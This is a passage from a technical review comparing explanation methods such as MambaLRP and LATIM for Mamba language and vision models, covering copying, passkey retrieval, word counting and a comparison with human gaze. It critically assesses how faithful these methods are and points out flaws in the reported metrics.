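MambaLRP ranks first in its own paper's removal tests and a close second in Kakati and Puhan's, but it does worse than chance on copying. These results don't directly contradict each other, because no study has run MambaLRP and LATIM on the same removal test. Neither Rezaei Jafari and colleagues nor Kakati and Puhan included LATIM in their comparisons, and Pitorro and Treviso didn't remove any tokens. The possible explanations below are therefore mostly inferences.

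MambaLRP traces a logit through the whole network, whereas LATIM's norm describes what one layer reads from each position. In copying, the logit depends on every step that produces the right token, including finding the place in the string and suppressing other tokens. The answer key marks only the final lookup, which a single layer's map can show clearly. Word alignment has a similar structure, and the best single-layer maps did better there too.

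The single-layer methods also benefited from how the researchers chose the layers. In the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso first observed where copying appeared, in layer 4 for Mamba-1 and layer 3 for Mamba-2, and took the maps from those layers. In the alignment test, they report the best of 24 or 48 layers and don't describe choosing it on separate sentences. Someone explaining a new prediction has no correct answers to use in choosing the layer.

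This choice doesn't explain LATIM's lead over the implicit attention matrix, since both got the same treatment, but it does affect the comparison with MambaLRP. With human references, the error rate of LATIM's best layer is only 0.03 or 0.04 below MambaLRP's, and a layer chosen in advance might lose that lead. With automatic references, the lead is at least 0.17, so choosing the layer in advance is less likely to erase it.

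Signed scores could explain part of the copying result. Suppose three of 100 tokens are relevant and a method gives them scores of +3, −1 and −2, with zero for all the others. Ranking the tokens from highest to lowest score gives an AUC of only 0.33 because two of the relevant tokens come last. Average precision is 0.35, far above the 0.07 or so expected from a random ranking, because the other relevant token comes first. Ranking by absolute value would raise both metrics to 1.

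MambaLRP also had a low AUC but a precision well above chance. If the test covers the 50 by 50 grid of source and copied tokens, 148 of the 2,500 pairs are relevant, so a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.06. MambaLRP scored 0.22. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers took absolute values of the scores. Signs can't fully explain the low AUC, though, because ALTI-Logit also gives signed scores and had an AUC of 0.85.

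The copying result is still a problem for MambaLRP. The task guarantees that the source token affects the whole network's prediction, which MambaLRP is meant to explain, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular layer. A good whole-network method may give some credit to other tokens, but it should not rank the source token below most of them.

Removal tests may in turn favour MambaLRP. They measure changes in a particular logit, and MambaLRP scores tokens by their effect on that logit. LATIM's norm ignores direction, so in a mixed film review it would give high scores to both strongly positive and strongly negative words. Removing both might leave the logit almost unchanged. We expect the norm to do worse in that test, even if it correctly shows which words a layer uses.

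A removal test on the copying models could settle this directly. It would mask source tokens in the order each method ranks them and track the logit of the next copied token. If the source tokens MambaLRP ranks low mattered most, MambaLRP would be wrong. If the tokens it ranks highest mattered more, the three diagonals would be the wrong ground truth for judging a whole-network explanation.

### Finding a hidden passkey

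Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used these maps to study how well Mamba remembers long texts. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, fine-tuned to follow instructions, to complete the phrase "The passkey is". They checked both the answer and whether the tokens with the highest relevance were where the passkey was hidden.

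They counted the top two tokens because the one just before the generated token usually ranked first. By this measure, MambaLRP located the passkey accurately. This supports both the model, which retrieved the number, and the method, which traced the output back to it. However, the test isn't hard, because a passkey stands out among repeated sentences.

In one failure, the text also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300", and the model had to generate 300 as the second part of the passkey. It did so correctly, but MambaLRP gave high relevance to the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model got the right answer from the wrong evidence, which an accuracy score would not show. Another possible explanation is that the model used the passkey and MambaLRP credited the wrong 300. Changing the room number and rerunning the model would distinguish these explanations.

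Pitorro and Treviso made the task harder by including several keys, each with its own number, in 1,024 tokens of text. The original Mamba-2 models, without further training, had these accuracies:

| Model | One key | Two keys: right one first | Two keys: right one second | Four keys: right one first | Four keys: right one later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 99.8% | 74.3% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 22.2% |
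| 370M | 100.0% | 65.4% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 26.7% |
| 780M | 99.8% | 76.9% | 59.1% | 82.0% | 53.4% |
| 1.4B | 99.3% | 81.7% | 43.6% | 64.4% | 31.8% |

Every model did better when the right key came first. The paper reports that accuracy falls by 38% with two keys and 101% with four when it comes later, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. The figures match the gap between the 370-million-parameter model's accuracy on the first key and on later keys, as a percentage of its later-key accuracy. As a percentage of first-key accuracy, the drops are 28% with two keys and 50% with four.

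The results suggest that retaining a number is easier for these models than matching it to its key. They hardly ever fail with one key, but with four, the two smallest models score close to the 25% expected from random choice when the right key isn't first. In Pitorro and Treviso's example, the 370-million-parameter model was prompted for the number belonging to "itchy-obligation" and output the complete number for "determined-consignment", which came earlier. The model had evidently retained that number but matched it to the wrong key.

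LATIM's map fits this explanation because it highlights both numbers. The implicit attention matrix highlights several less useful strings, such as "determined" and "mentioned", so LATIM's map is easier to understand. But the evidence for a bias towards the first key comes from the accuracies, not the map. Nobody removed the first number to test whether the model would then find the right one.

The first-key bias is also surprising because Mamba's decay should favour recent content. With only two keys, the models get the second wrong more often even though it is more recent, so decay alone can't explain their mistakes. The layers may write the first number more strongly than later ones, which comparing step sizes could test.

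### Counting words and using distant context

In another task, the model had to name the three most frequent words in a list of made-up words. Pitorro and Treviso found that even a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-2 struggled. In their example, the model named the two most frequent words correctly, but its third choice, "uqbcrh", was less common than "ejhkip".

The most frequent word, "fdcvcu", occurred 68 times. LATIM's scores, averaged over layers, were much higher for the word's first few occurrences than for the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this declining focus may explain why the model can't count. They also suggest that the model chose its third word partly by the word's form, because it didn't focus on the word it should have named.

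These are reasonable hypotheses, but a single example can't establish them. The model could also identify a word as frequent from its first few occurrences and not need to write later ones as strongly. Low scores for later occurrences would then reflect a strategy that works for the most common word, even if it fails for less common ones. Removing equal numbers of early and late occurrences would show which ones the answer depends on.

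Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about long texts. They took 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had a 130-million-parameter Mamba generate ten more tokens as a summary. For each generated token, they recorded how far back its ten most relevant input tokens were. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from across the whole text. For example, when the model gave 1972 as an album's release date, MambaLRP highlighted earlier dates and evidence for that year.

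They think this demonstrates Mamba's long-range ability. The analysis shows that distant tokens can be among the ten most relevant, but not how much they matter, since every prediction has ten most relevant tokens. It also doesn't measure whether the summaries were correct. A model can draw on a distant date and still fail to match a number to its key, so the HotpotQA and passkey results are compatible.

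### Comparing maps with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* takes people as the reference. The researchers compared explanations of three kinds of image model with eye-tracking recordings. They trained the models only to classify images, so any similarity to human gaze arose without direct supervision. The recordings came from three quite different situations:

| Images | People | Task |
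|---|---|---|
| Birds | 25 people without expert knowledge | Compare two species, then classify one bird |
| Chest X-rays | One radiologist | Read the X-ray without the patient's history |
| Faces | 20 students and staff | Look freely for three seconds |

The MambaLRP maps for Vision Mamba agreed well with the radiologist. On natural images, the maps overlapped with human gaze but distributed their intensity differently. The overlap score was sometimes close to its maximum of 1 while the correlation was close to zero.

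For example, if a model's map gives four regions 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of its relevance, and people give them 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of their attention, the correlation is exactly zero. The overlap score, called Jensen-Shannon similarity, is still 0.985, because both maps cover the whole image fairly evenly. A high overlap score on its own is therefore weak evidence that the model's map matches people's attention.

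Each kind of model in the study also has its own explanation methods, so a difference between Vision Mamba and a vision transformer could come from the architecture or from the methods. The researchers discard MambaLRP's negative scores, since gaze has no equivalent of evidence against a class. Their formula for MambaLRP holds the gate constant, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found less faithful than dividing the relevance equally.

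Even a better comparison with gaze would not test faithfulness. People look at a region for many reasons. Someone viewing a face freely isn't trying to solve the model's classification task, and a radiologist may spend time on a healthy area to rule out a disease. A map that highlighted the centre of every image could also agree with people fairly well without using any information about the model.

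Models may also rely on things that people ignore. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which MambaLRP gives high relevance to a Chinese watermark. If the classifier uses the watermark, a faithful map should highlight it, although most people would look at the object. A map that highlighted only the object would better match where people look, but it would hide the model's mistake.
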